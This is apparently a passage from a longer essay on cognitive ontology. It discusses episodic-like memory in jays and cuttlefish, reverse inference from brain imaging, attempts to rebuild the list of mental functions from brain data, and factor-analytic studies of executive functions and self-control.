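The most persistent alternative explanation is that jays judge how long ago they hid food by the strength of the memory. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, point out that memory traces fade with time, so a jay could treat worms as fresh if its memory of hiding them is strong and as rotten if it is faint. One argument against this is that rats with damage to the hippocampus can no longer tell which of two things came first, even though trace strength still affects how accurately they recognise things. Suddendorf and Corballis reply that rats may need the hippocampus to use trace strength as a cue.

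The experiments with jays do not rule out such a clock. A jay could learn that a faint trace means "ripe" instead of "rotten", which would explain the results with ripening food. It could have a separate trace for each cache, which would let it tell Monday's worms from Friday's. It could also change how faint a trace must be to mean "rotten" when it learns that worms rot sooner. But a jay that did all this would have a memory that combined a food, a place and a measure of elapsed time, and would use it flexibly, so it would meet all three requirements. The clock is therefore better understood as a possible mechanism for the "when" in episodic-like memory than as an alternative to such memory. It is an alternative to the further claim that the jay thinks back to an earlier event.

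A fixed learned rule such as "avoid worms after five days" cannot explain why jays changed their searches after learning something new about decay. A more general rule, such as "avoid food that has probably rotted", can explain it, but a jay can apply that rule only if it has some record of where each food is and how old it is.

### Knowing and remembering

In *Mental time travel in animals?* (2003), Thomas Suddendorf and Janie Busby argue that what-where-when memory is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. It isn't sufficient because most people know what happened at their birth, and where and when, but nobody remembers it. Likewise, hiding a worm might change a jay's brain in a way that later guides its search, without the jay having any thought about the past. The jay might simply know that there is good food on the left. Nor is what-where-when memory necessary, since people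 can vividly remember an event while being wrong or unsure about the details. Suddendorf, for example, recalled meeting a fascinating character in the Philippines, or possibly Indonesia, in the early 1990s or possibly the late 1980s. He and Busby suggested the more neutral name "www-memory".

The example of birth is not an entirely fair counterexample to the criterion, because people learn about their birth from others, whereas the jays had to rely on a single experience of their own. Suddendorf and Corballis give a better example. A person can know where the car keys are without remembering putting them there. That knowledge comes from the person's own experience, and it could easily include a rough idea of how long the keys have been there.

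Findings from humans support the other half of the objection. Davies and Clayton report that people sometimes fail tests of episodic-like memory, and that those who do well on one such test do not necessarily do well on another. If people with normal episodic memory can fail, an animal's failure does not show that it lacks episodic memory.

Clayton and her colleagues replied to this kind of criticism by asking what evidence would satisfy the critics. They had not claimed that jays relive the past, and had argued that if episodic memory requires a conscious experience that only language can reveal, nobody could refute the claim that it is unique to humans. Suddendorf and Busby accepted that a scientific claim should be refutable, but thought that other behaviour could refute this one. In their view, people rebuild the past from fragments rather than replaying it like a recording. They can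 use the same fragments to imagine events that have not happened, which is useful mainly for planning. An animal with this ability should be able to prepare for needs it does not yet have.

Clayton and Suddendorf, who had taken opposite sides on this question, later helped design a preregistered 2020 experiment in which New Caledonian crows prepared for specific future uses of tools. Davies and Clayton consider it some of the strongest evidence of planning in animals, though they describe the field as highly controversial. Even if the crows did plan, the experiment tested a different species on a different task, so it does not settle how scrub jays find their worms.

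Jays in the original experiment had learned during training that food and time mattered, so they had a reason to memorise both. People, however, often remember details that seemed unimportant at the time. To test for this kind of memory in animals, Thomas Zentall and colleagues introduced the "unexpected question" in 2001. They trained pigeons to report whether they had just pecked, then asked for this report when the pigeons had no reason to expect it. Rats, dogs and dolphins have since passed tests of this kind. An animal that cannot foresee the question cannot prepare an answer, so it must retrieve something about the event afterwards. Passing the test still does not show whether the animal relives the event.

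### From jays to cuttlefish

Researchers have since applied the what-where-when criterion to magpies, rats, mice, dogs, apes and other animals. The results often depend on the details of the task. Black-capped chickadees, which also store food, remembered "when" in a task based on storing food but not in an artificial one. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards* reports that chimpanzees relied on associations between rewards and locations, whereas an earlier experiment had found evidence of episodic-like memory in great apes.

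Failures are hard to interpret because an animal may have a capacity but not use it in a strange setting. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, compare this with the case of gibbons, which did worse than other apes at picking up a stick to pull in food. Gibbons live in trees and have hands poorly suited to picking things up from the ground. When experimenters placed the objects at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as the other apes.

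The evidence also extends to cuttlefish, molluscs whose ancestors diverged from those of jays more than 550 million years ago. Christelle Jozet-Alves, Clayton and a colleague reported in 2013 that cuttlefish keep track of what they have eaten, where and how long ago. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) found that old cuttlefish did as well as younger ones, unlike humans, whose episodic memory declines with age. Another experiment tested source memory, which is memory of how one acquired a piece of information, and found that cuttlefish could indicate whether they had seen or smelled a particular food.

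In rats and mice, damage to the hippocampus impairs performance on what-where-when tests, and in humans it severely impairs episodic memory. Birds have a hippocampus, but it lacks the rich input from other brain regions that the mammalian one receives. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus and rely on the vertical lobe, which resembles it in some connections and functions. A functionalist could take this as a case of multiple realisation, in which very different nervous systems have the same capacity. Davies and Clayton more cautiously suggest that the same test may measure different memory processes in different animals.

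Their caution is justified because most studies of other species have tested only content, the first of the three requirements. Researchers have found evidence of an integrated structure in rats and apes, and of flexible use in rats, but little in other species. An animal that passes only the content test might be relying on the kind of chain that experiments showed the jays did not use. So "episodic-like memory" often means less in reports on other species than in reports on scrub jays.

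### What "-like" gained and left open

The suffix "-like" let researchers study memory for events without first settling whether animals are conscious of the past. It also gave them a testable claim about jays, which would have failed if the Degrade group had kept searching for old worms. Language model researchers have used terms such as "functional emotions" and "quasi-beliefs" for a similar purpose.

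But "-like" can mean either that an animal has shown the behavioural signs of episodic memory and nobody knows whether it relives the event, or that it has a different and perhaps more limited kind of memory. Davies and Clayton allow for both meanings. They point out that a human can take a test of episodic-like memory, in which case the term describes only the method of testing, but they also say that the animal system may be fundamentally different. In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023), the philosopher Alexandria Boyle treats such disputes as questions about natural kinds.

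The intended meaning of "episodic memory" matters when others use the results. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* treats episodic memory as an indicator of consciousness and cites the scrub jay experiments as evidence that birds have it. Those experiments could support a conclusion about consciousness only if what-where-when memory usually comes with conscious recollection. Clayton and Dickinson added the suffix "-like" because they had no way to test whether it does.

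## What one brain region does: imaging and the list of mental functions

The arguments about rats and jays were mostly about whether an animal had a capacity that psychologists already accepted in humans. Brain imaging raised doubts about the human capacities themselves. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks oxygen in the blood, which increases where neurons have been active. In a typical experiment, people do two tasks that should differ in a single mental process, and researchers assign that process to the regions more active in one task than in the other. Thousands of these comparisons have shown that most regions are active in many tasks and that most capacities involve many regions. Researchers call this a many-to-many mapping between functions and regions.

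The modern debate over cognitive ontology largely dates from a 2005 paper in which the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed one such region. This was the left posterior lateral fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain towards the back. The philosopher Colin Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, describes how it got its best-known name. Laurent Cohen and colleagues found in 2000 that the region was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards, and concluded that it identifies the visual form of words. Many researchers still call it the "visual word form area". Price and Friston pointed out that the region also responds in comparisons such as these:

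- naming pictures, as opposed to reading the names of the same objects
- making decisions about objects that concern actions, as opposed to size
- naming patches of colour
- reading Braille words by touch, as opposed to Braille nonwords

The visual word form area is active when people name colour patches, which involves no written words, and when they read Braille, which doesn't require vision, so both "visual" and "word form" looked doubtful as descriptions of what it does. Other researchers have suggested that the region processes the structure of objects in general, or that it connects what people see with sounds and meanings.

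Price and Friston proposed the label "sensorimotor integration" because every task that activates the region seems to require combining perceptual and motor information. They reasoned that a region's connections limit what it can do, but that its contribution to a particular task depends on which other regions it interacts with. In their view, no region is devoted to recognising words, which instead depends on interactions between early visual stages and later stages of reading. A good label should therefore cover everything a region does. A full set of such labels would let researchers predict which regions a task will activate from the functions it requires, and infer the functions from the regions. Price and Friston thought this would require changing psychologists' existing list of functions, which was based on the behaviour of healthy people and patients with brain damage.

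Klein illustrates the idea with a computer subroutine that converts signals into frequencies. An image program uses it to find detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The subroutine seems to have many functions if we describe what it does for each program, but only one if we describe the conversion itself.

Klein doubts that brain regions can be described so neatly. Nearly all of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information at some level of description, so the new label does not explain why this region in particular is active when people read. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label could rule out. Klein compares the region to a piston in a diesel truck with an engine brake. The piston usually drives the truck, but slows it by compressing air when the brake is on. A description that covers both jobs, such as "affects the truck's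 speed", is true of almost everything under the bonnet.

Later experiments suggest that the first label was too narrow, though they do not show that Price and Friston's was right. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, sighted people took a course in reading Braille by touch. Magnetic pulses over the visual word form area then made them less accurate at reading Braille words, while pulses at two control sites did not. This is better evidence than activity alone, because a region can be active in a task without contributing to it. A defender of the original label could still reply that sighted readers picture the letters they touch. Chauhan, McCook and White (2024) report in *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* that researchers still disagree about the region's function, because it responds to more than words, its response changes with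 the task, and studies differ somewhat on its location.

### Inferring a mental process from brain activity

If a region does many things, activity there is poor evidence that someone is doing any one of them. Yet researchers often infer a particular mental process from activity in one region. One team scanned people while they punished cheats in an economic game and saw activity in the striatum, which other studies had linked to reward. The team inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this "reverse inference", because it runs from brain activity to a mental process, whereas an imaging experiment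 normally starts with a process and looks for the activity.

A reverse inference is logically valid only if the region is active only when the process occurs. It can still provide evidence otherwise, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. His example was Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain that neurologists have associated with speech since the 1860s. He looked for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide in this area, using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

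| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 percent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5 percent. Bayes' theorem combines these rates with the prior, which is how likely the researcher thought it was, before seeing the scan, that the task involved language:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) / [P(active | language) × P(language) + P(active | other) × P(other)]

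With a prior of 0.5, the probability that the task involved language is 0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5), or about 0.69. The odds have therefore risen from 1 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the new odds to the old, is about 2.3, and by a common convention a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

Researchers also tend to use reverse inference on tasks they did not design to involve the process, so the prior should often be lower than 0.5. If it is 0.2, activity in Broca's area raises the probability that the task involved language to only 0.36.

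The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the region. Poldrack found a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same point, but only 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so activity somewhere within it is even weaker evidence than his main example suggests.

All these figures depend on the list of functions that BrainMap used to classify experiments. The list divided memory into explicit, implicit and working memory, and language into five parts such as syntax and speech, but did not divide attention. Poldrack thought such coarse categories were unlikely to match the organisation of the mind. Broca's area was inactive in 703 of the language comparisons, perhaps because it does something that only some uses of language require. If so, activity there might be strong evidence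 for that process, but nobody could calculate how strong from a database with no category for it. Some of the 199 other comparisons may also have involved language, for instance if people silently named what they saw. Poldrack concluded that strong reverse inferences would require a detailed cognitive ontology.

He pointed out that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. A jay's search for peanuts is evidence of episodic-like memory only to the extent that the jay would be less likely to search for them without such memory.

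Researchers can sometimes use imaging to decide between theories without knowing what each brain region does. Henson (2006) described a "forward inference" based on qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain. For example, if one theory holds that two tasks use the same processes and another holds that they do not, such a difference between the tasks favours the second theory.

### The Cognitive Atlas and decoding

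Poldrack had suggested that a consortium of scientists should write the missing ontology, as geneticists had done for the functions of genes. In 2011 he and his colleagues introduced the Cognitive Atlas, an online list of mental processes and the tasks researchers use to measure them. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* (Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues, 2014) compares the Atlas to Wikipedia, because contributors build it together. Its entries include the claim that the "pattern comparison task" measures "processing capacity". Recording such a claim makes researchers' assumptions explicit, so that others can dispute them, but does not show that the task has construct validity. The Atlas also did not produce a single agreed vocabulary. When Hastings and colleagues searched a large collection of biomedical ontologies for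 "memory", they got more than 150 terms from 30 ontologies, and some basic terms had conflicting definitions.

Others used ontologies to improve decoding, which Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define as using brain images to classify mental activity. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, combined data from 30 studies, covering 837 participants and 196 experimental conditions. They labelled each condition with terms from an ontology, such as "faces", "places" or "left hand", and grouped the terms that researchers usually compare. They trained a program first to distinguish related terms, such as faces from places, and then to combine these distinctions to predict every term that applied to an image. They tested it on studies they had left out of the training.

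The program usually identified which terms applied to a new study, and it did better than several standard methods. It distinguished between looking at faces, places and words, and between hearing voices and hearing other sounds. It also found separate areas for mental arithmetic and rapid eye movements, although these activate almost the same parts of the parietal lobe. However, it was poor at recognising when people were looking at digits. It did better with new people from studies it was trained on than with new studies, which suggests that it had partly learned the details of particular experiments.

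Most of the labels also describe what people saw, heard or did, not the mental processes involved. Of the fewer than 20 labels, hardly any besides "language" and "calculation" would count as a capacity in a psychology textbook. Varoquaux and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data on higher-level processes, and that researchers often disagree about whether a given task involves, say, working memory.

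The missing labels affected the results. The program linked calculation to a part of the cerebellum that earlier studies had linked to working memory. The researchers suggest this is because mental arithmetic relies heavily on working memory, for which their ontology had no term. The program also linked the visual word form area to words, but it had no label for reading Braille or naming colours. Activity there may well be a good sign that someone is looking at words if the alternatives are faces, places and checkerboards. Price and Friston argued that the region also does other things, and this test could not have shown whether they were right.

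### Rebuilding the list from brain data

Some researchers think the mapping between brain regions and mental functions looks many-to-many because the list of functions is wrong. No single substance corresponds to the alchemists' "earth", so chemists were right to replace the term, and a better set of mental functions might likewise match the brain much more closely. Some of these researchers would use brain data to merge or remove familiar categories, as one team suggested for a component of cognitive control. Others would replace most of the familiar categories with new dimensions derived from patterns of brain activity.

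In one such project, reported in *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity and a Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Database*, Kurashige, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of imaging papers for about 700 terms, nearly all from the Cognitive Atlas. For 109 of the terms, they could map the brain locations that papers using the term tended to report. They then scanned people at rest to find which parts of the brain rise and fall in activity together with the regions on each map. By analysing these connections, they reduced the 109 functions to six factors, named "concept processing", "action and expression", "vision and attention", "executive function", "value and judgment" and "memory".

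The result still depends partly on traditional psychology. The maps depend on the words used in the papers, so if psychologists use "attention" for two unrelated processes, its map will mix them. Kurashige and colleagues also had to name the six factors, and they chose familiar terms. The analysis can show that some terms go together, but it cannot easily reveal a function that psychologists have no word for.

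Sarah Genon and colleagues (2018) proposed starting with a region instead. Researchers would use large databases to find every process associated with the region, then look for one computation that explains them all. For the hippocampus, that computation would have to explain spatial navigation, episodic memory, detecting novelty and imagining the future, among other things. De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, argue that this approach has its own serious difficulties and recommend slower, piecemeal work that includes clarifying the concepts. They add that the underlying findings can be shaky. For example, psychologists long held that the patient H.M., who could not form new episodic memories after brain surgery, had intact working memory. According to De Brigard and Gessell, this conclusion came from a single test of repeating digits, which does not measure everything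 that "working memory" covers.

Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver (2022) raise a more basic objection, that the brain does not come already divided into mechanisms. Two mechanisms can be different kinds in a detailed description and the same kind in a more abstract one. Researchers must also decide which activity belongs to a mechanism and which merely makes it possible. To make these decisions, they need some idea of the capacity they want to explain, so they cannot derive a list of capacities from the brain alone.

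Brain data can still help revise the list. Researchers can start with a provisional set of capacities, look for mechanisms and then correct the set. This is how Packard and McGaugh used injections to correct the picture of what rats know. They could do so only because they had designed their experiment around an existing distinction between learning a place and learning a turn.

### Keeping psychology's categories

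Another response is that nobody should have expected mental functions to match brain regions one to one. There is no "tennis forehand area" in the brain, as Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez put it in 1993, because a forehand combines many simpler operations. That is no reason for coaches to stop talking about forehands. If reading is also a combination of operations, it will involve many regions, and each of these will help with other tasks. Different tissue might also carry out the same capacity in different people, or in the same person at different times. This possibility, called multiple realisation, is a further reason not to expect a neat match.

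A neat match can even be misleading. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors do a small part of general-purpose computation, but by the logic of many brain studies they would be "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

At a workshop in Bressanone, Italy, in 2005, the psychologist Max Coltheart asked what psychologists had learned about the mind from imaging so far. He was sceptical, and questioned its value as evidence in cognitive psychology compared with measures of behaviour. But anyone who rejects imaging evidence entirely must settle the list of mental functions by behavioural experiments alone, and such experiments left several explanations of the rats' shortcuts open for decades.

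One can defend the existing categories without going that far. *Concepts*, a commentary on the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's book about cognitive ontology, gives two reasons why the brain activity associated with one capacity might vary. Researchers may be wrong to assume that their tasks all measure the same capacity. Or different memories may involve different tissue of the same type, so that the capacity matches a type of tissue rather than a region. Only the first would be a reason to revise the list of mental functions, and finding different regions active in two memory tasks does not show which is correct.

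### Functions that depend on context

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that brain regions have many uses because of how brains evolve and develop. According to his theory of neural reuse, which he develops in *After Phrenology* (2014), brains acquire new abilities largely by combining existing circuits in new ways, and the circuits keep their earlier uses. For example, people have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for a region to have evolved for reading, so the visual word form area must have been able to do something else before people used it to read. On this theory, we should expect a many-to-many mapping between regions and functions, and a region's function depends partly on what the rest of the brain is doing. Researchers have found that circuits in language models can also take part in more than one task.

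Klein similarly thinks we should keep specific descriptions and state the context in which they hold. If a region identifies words when people read, we can infer from its activity that someone who is reading is identifying words. We could not infer this if they were naming colours. This is a good reply to the many-to-many problem because it explains how activity in a region with several functions can still be informative.

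It is hard to tell when two tasks belong to the same context. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that part of the fusiform cortex was more active when people looked at faces than at houses. They regarded face recognition as a distinct process and took the result to support a specialised module for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but regarded face and house recognition as two forms of one process. They concluded that a single distributed system does both, and that faces and houses make different demands on it. The two teams disagreed about what the tasks were, so more data of the same kind could not easily settle the disagreement.

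Klein proposes testing such assumptions by checking whether supposedly similar tasks activate similar networks of brain regions. For example, he found that moral decisions activate much the same network as other tasks in which people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He therefore suggests that moral reasoning is a form of this more general social thinking, and that different kinds of dilemma place different demands on one network instead of using separate ones. But judging whether two networks are similar enough raises the problem of abstraction again, since any two networks will be alike in some respects.

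Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, goes further and argues that classifying tasks matters more than classifying cognitive functions. He explains behaviour by the information processing people need to assess the situation and do the particular task, so he thinks researchers should pay more attention to how tasks are structured and how they differ.

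### Several lists, and the case of language and memory

Pluralists give up the assumption that there is one correct list of mental functions. They can accept that a brain region can be assigned to several functions, because different ways of dividing up the mind may be useful for different purposes. A neurologist trying to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, for instance, may need to divide memory differently from a psychologist studying how people learn vocabulary.

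*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes a procedure for listing mental functions. Researchers collect all the tasks that supposedly measure a capacity such as working memory, then group them in several ways, for example by similarity of brain activity, by their history in the literature and by experts' ratings. They weight each grouping to suit their purpose, combine the groupings, test the result in use and only then name the categories. In a hypothetical example, five working memory tasks fall into two groups, which might be called "maintenance" and "manipulation". Repeating digits in order would probably belong to the first. The proposal does not yet include a way to choose the weights. Without some constraint on them, researchers could get whatever categories they wanted, so the test has to be one that a bad list can fail.

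Piai, Madan and Francken (2025), in *Language and/or memory*, applied similar ideas to whether language and memory are separate capacities. They focused on two abilities, finding words and recalling events. Some patients have lost one and kept the other, which is the traditional reason for treating them as separate. But more recent findings connect them. Three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus had passed standard language tests but named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. People with a progressive language disorder also did worse than healthy people on tests of episodic memory, even when the material was not verbal.

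Recordings of the brain's electrical activity provide further evidence. In one task, people read the start of a sentence and then named a picture of a cow. After "The farmer milked a", they could retrieve the word before they saw the picture, but after "The child drew a" they could not. When they retrieved the word early, rhythms between about 8 and 25 cycles per second were weaker and rhythms between 2 and 8 were stronger. Researchers have seen much the same changes when people recognise something they encountered earlier.

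Piai and colleagues conclude that people use the same neuronal infrastructure to retrieve words and events, but they reject the further claim that language and memory are the same domain. The rhythms are compatible with almost any relationship between the two. Language could be a kind of memory, depend on memory or merely influence it, and researchers often don't specify which they mean. The choice of method also matters, because two processes might use the same regions but produce different rhythms there.

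Piai and colleagues had presented this work at a 2024 workshop in Bressanone. In an informal audience poll, most respondents thought that overlapping brain activity was not a good criterion for treating word retrieval and episodic memory as one domain. Most also rejected impairment of both after brain damage as a criterion. The field relies heavily on both kinds of evidence, so researchers who agreed about every result could still disagree about the list of mental functions.

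Piai and colleagues recommend stating the purpose of each study and the relationship it is meant to establish. This would remove some confusion, but some disagreements are about facts rather than purposes. One example is whether people with damage to the hippocampus have trouble finding words. If they do, that counts against any list of mental functions that implies they should not.

### Classifying capacities by descent

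In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2023) complains that those who want to revise the cognitive ontology rely mainly on fMRI studies of human brains. In her view, they start from human abilities, so a study of monkeys or crows can only show how closely an animal resembles a human and cannot change their categories. She argues that biologists do not treat other traits this way. For example, a dog's vision differs from a human's, but biologists still call it vision rather than "vision-like".

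Figdor suggests borrowing biologists' distinction between a character, which many species can share, and a phenotype, which is one species' version of it. The forelimb is a character, and the human arm and the bat's wing are two of its phenotypes. Likewise, episodic memory might be a character that humans and jays have in different forms. The conscious reliving that Tulving required could then be a feature of the human form rather than part of the definition of episodic memory.

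In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu propose that two species have the same capacity if it results from the same developmental mechanism, conserved through evolution, and that mechanism is necessary for the capacity and cannot be replaced by another. Their example is human syntax and birdsong. Babies and young songbirds both need to hear adults early in life, and both practise, babies by babbling and songbirds by producing rough early song. Neurons that are essential for song learning also resemble some cell types in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu do not conclude that syntax and birdsong are the same capacity, because nobody has yet identified all the necessary parts of either mechanism.

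This approach offers a simple answer to the many-to-many problem. If a capacity's identity depends on how it develops, two capacities can share a region in adults and still be distinct, and one capacity can involve different regions in different species. The test also takes account of learning and the environment, which an adult brain scan leaves out. However, researchers would still have to decide where a developmental mechanism begins and ends, and Francken, Slors and Craver found the same kind of decision troublesome for mechanisms in the adult brain.

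Classifying by descent can also separate capacities that serve the same function. Cuttlefish and jays both pass what-where-when tests, but they are so distantly related that they may well have evolved this ability independently. If so, Krickel and Goddu's test would count it as two capacities. Figdor's scheme is more permissive, because biologists also recognise characters that evolved more than once, such as communicating by sound.

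A machine has no place in a family tree of species, so neither approach gives a direct way to classify its abilities. Figdor contrasts her scheme with a "cybernetic" one, common in cognitive science and AI, in which it does not matter what a system is made of or how it originated. One definition in that tradition describes memory as a change in a system's internal structure that results from experience and alters how the system later responds. People, bacteria and machines can all have memory in this sense. But like "sensorimotor integration", the definition is too broad to predict much about what any particular system can remember.

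## Self-control: does one word name one capacity?

Psychologists were revising their lists of mental functions long before they could scan brains, by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores were correlated. Self-control is a good case for this method because psychologists measure it in two different ways. Some ask people to rate how impulsive or disciplined they are. Others time people on laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which the word "blue" might appear in red ink and the person has to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. If both methods measure one capacity, people who rate themselves as more disciplined should tend to do better on the tasks.

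### What gives a construct its meaning

Psychologists call a capacity or trait that nobody can observe directly a "construct". Paul Meehl helped to distinguish hypothetical constructs from summaries of data in 1948. In 1955, he and Lee Cronbach asked how to show that a test measures the construct it is named after when there is no direct measurement to compare it with. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) describes their answer and recommends it to people who test AI systems. A construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawlike relations that connect it to other constructs and to things we can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores relate to other measurements as the network predicts.

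Part of a network for self-control might look like this:

- People who score well on one test of self-control tend to score well on the others.
- These scores are less closely related to scores for something else, such as reading speed.
- People with high scores drink less and save more.

A failed prediction could mean that the test is poor, that the network contains a false claim, or that the construct does not exist, and the failure alone does not show which.

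Denny Borsboom doubts that a network can determine the meaning of many psychological terms. He holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead asked whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben thinks the three accounts can complement one another. A network is useful even if Borsboom is right, because causal claims must also yield predictions.

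### One factor or two

Factor analysis is the usual way to test the part of a network that concerns correlations between tests. It explains these correlations by latent variables, or factors, which nobody measures directly. A test's "loading" on a factor is, in the simplest case, the correlation between the two. Any variation in a test's scores that the factors do not explain is either specific to that test or random error.

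Suppose 500 people take four tests. Two measure how well they can stop a movement at a signal, and two measure how long they will wait for a larger reward. If two tests depend on the same factor and have nothing else in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.7 throughout, the possible models predict these correlations:

| Pair of tests | One factor | Two unrelated factors | Two factors correlated at 0.6 |
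|---|---|---|---|
| Both stopping | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Both waiting | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0 | 0.29 |

If the real correlations match the last column, a single factor cannot explain them, even if the loadings differ. With one factor, the stopping–stopping correlation times the waiting–waiting correlation equals the product of all four loadings. If we pair each stopping test with a different waiting test, the product of those two correlations should be the same. In the last column, the first product is 0.24 and the second is 0.08. Stopping and waiting are better described as different abilities, though people who are good at one are often good at the other.

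### Three executive functions

The best-known study of this kind concerned executive functions, the general-purpose processes with which people control their thoughts and actions. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) gave 137 students at the University of Colorado nine tasks, three for each of three proposed functions. Shifting means moving between tasks, for example by alternately adding 3 to and subtracting 3 from the numbers in a list. Updating means replacing old information in memory with new, as when someone has to recall the last four letters of a list without knowing when it will end. Inhibition means holding back a habitual response, as in the Stroop task.

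No two tasks had a correlation above 0.34. Executive tasks can correlate weakly even when they measure related functions, because every such task also depends on other abilities. A student who is slow at naming colours, for example, will do badly on the Stroop task however good their inhibition is. Miyake and colleagues therefore used only what the three tasks for each function had in common. They also used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tests belong to which factor and then check how well that grouping fits the data. In exploratory factor analysis, the data determine the grouping.

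The correlations between the three factors were much higher than those between single tasks, at 0.56 for shifting and updating, 0.63 for updating and inhibition, and 0.42 for shifting and inhibition. Three related factors fitted the data significantly better than a single factor or three unrelated ones, which is the "unity and diversity" of the title. But 137 people is a small sample for this purpose. The correlation between updating and inhibition could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.96, and the statistical test only narrowly rejected a model that merged the two functions.

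Better support came from more complicated tasks. Psychologists often use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, to test planning. Miyake and colleagues predicted that it would depend on inhibition, because players must resist moving a disc straight towards its final position. Inhibition predicted the students' scores, and shifting predicted how often they kept sorting cards by an outdated rule. A nomological network should contain links like these. None of the three functions predicted how well students did two tasks at once, although many psychologists had expected shifting to matter.

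Later factor analyses have not converged on one structure. A review of 46 samples with 9,756 people, also called *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, found that researchers had accepted models ranging from a single factor to several nested factors. The structure they usually accepted varied with age, and for preschool children it had one or two factors.

In *Towards an Ontology of Cognitive Control*, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010) tested whether a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, could identify the components of cognitive control from maps of brain activity. It could distinguish components such as working memory and response inhibition, but it could not isolate task switching, which is close to what Miyake and colleagues called shifting. Similarly, *Characterising the unity and diversity of executive functions* compared brain activity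 in the same people across several tasks. It found no significant difference between switching and updating, although switching activated parts of the right parietal lobe more than inhibition did.

That could mean task switching is not a distinct capacity. But *Defining an Ontology of Cognitive Control Requires Attention to Component Interactions* (2011) argues that components of control may interact in complicated ways during a task, so tasks and components need not match. For instance, changing to a new rule plausibly involves updating the rule in mind and suppressing the old one. A classifier would then have trouble identifying switching even if some people were consistently better at it than others. Figdor (2011) replied to Lenartowicz and colleagues that a useful list of capacities depends on a useful list of tasks, because a term like "task switching" keeps its meaning only if researchers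 keep using the same tasks to study it.

### Tasks against questionnaires

Miyake and colleagues chose tasks to fit three functions they already had in mind. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) used a broader range of measures in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*. They defined self-regulation as the ability to regulate one's behaviour in the service of longer-term goals, and included measures of many other things so that the data could reveal its boundaries. They recruited 522 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to complete 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, which yielded 193 measures.

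Scores on the tasks and questionnaires were almost unrelated, and neither set could predict the other, even where both were meant to measure the same thing, such as impulsivity. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore analysed them separately and found 12 factors in the questionnaires and five in the tasks.

None of the five task factors was self-control. One covered preferences between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. Three concerned quick decisions: how efficiently people take in information, how cautious they are, and how long they need to perceive something and press a key. The last covered slower tasks that allow for strategy, including tests of working memory. The standard measure of how fast someone can cancel a movement was part of the factor for perceiving and pressing. How researchers interpret a factor depends on which other tests they include. Eisenberg and colleagues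 point out that a study without the other measures of perceiving and pressing would probably have found a separate factor and interpreted it as inhibition.

The choice of factors is also partly a matter of convenience, because researchers can rotate them, like the grid on a map, without changing how well they fit the data. MacCorquodale and Meehl had noticed the same freedom in Hull's equation for habit strength. Partly for this reason, Eisenberg and colleagues also looked for clusters of measures. Among the questionnaires they found two neighbouring clusters, one mostly about impulsivity and the other about long-term goals, and they thought the pair could reasonably be called "self-control".

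They then tried to predict eight self-reported outcomes, including smoking, binge drinking, obesity, mental health and income. To avoid overstating their success, they made predictions only for people whose data they had not used to fit the equations. The questionnaire factors predicted an average of 10 percent of the variation in an outcome, with a range of 3 to 29 percent. The task factors predicted 1 percent on average and 6 percent at best.

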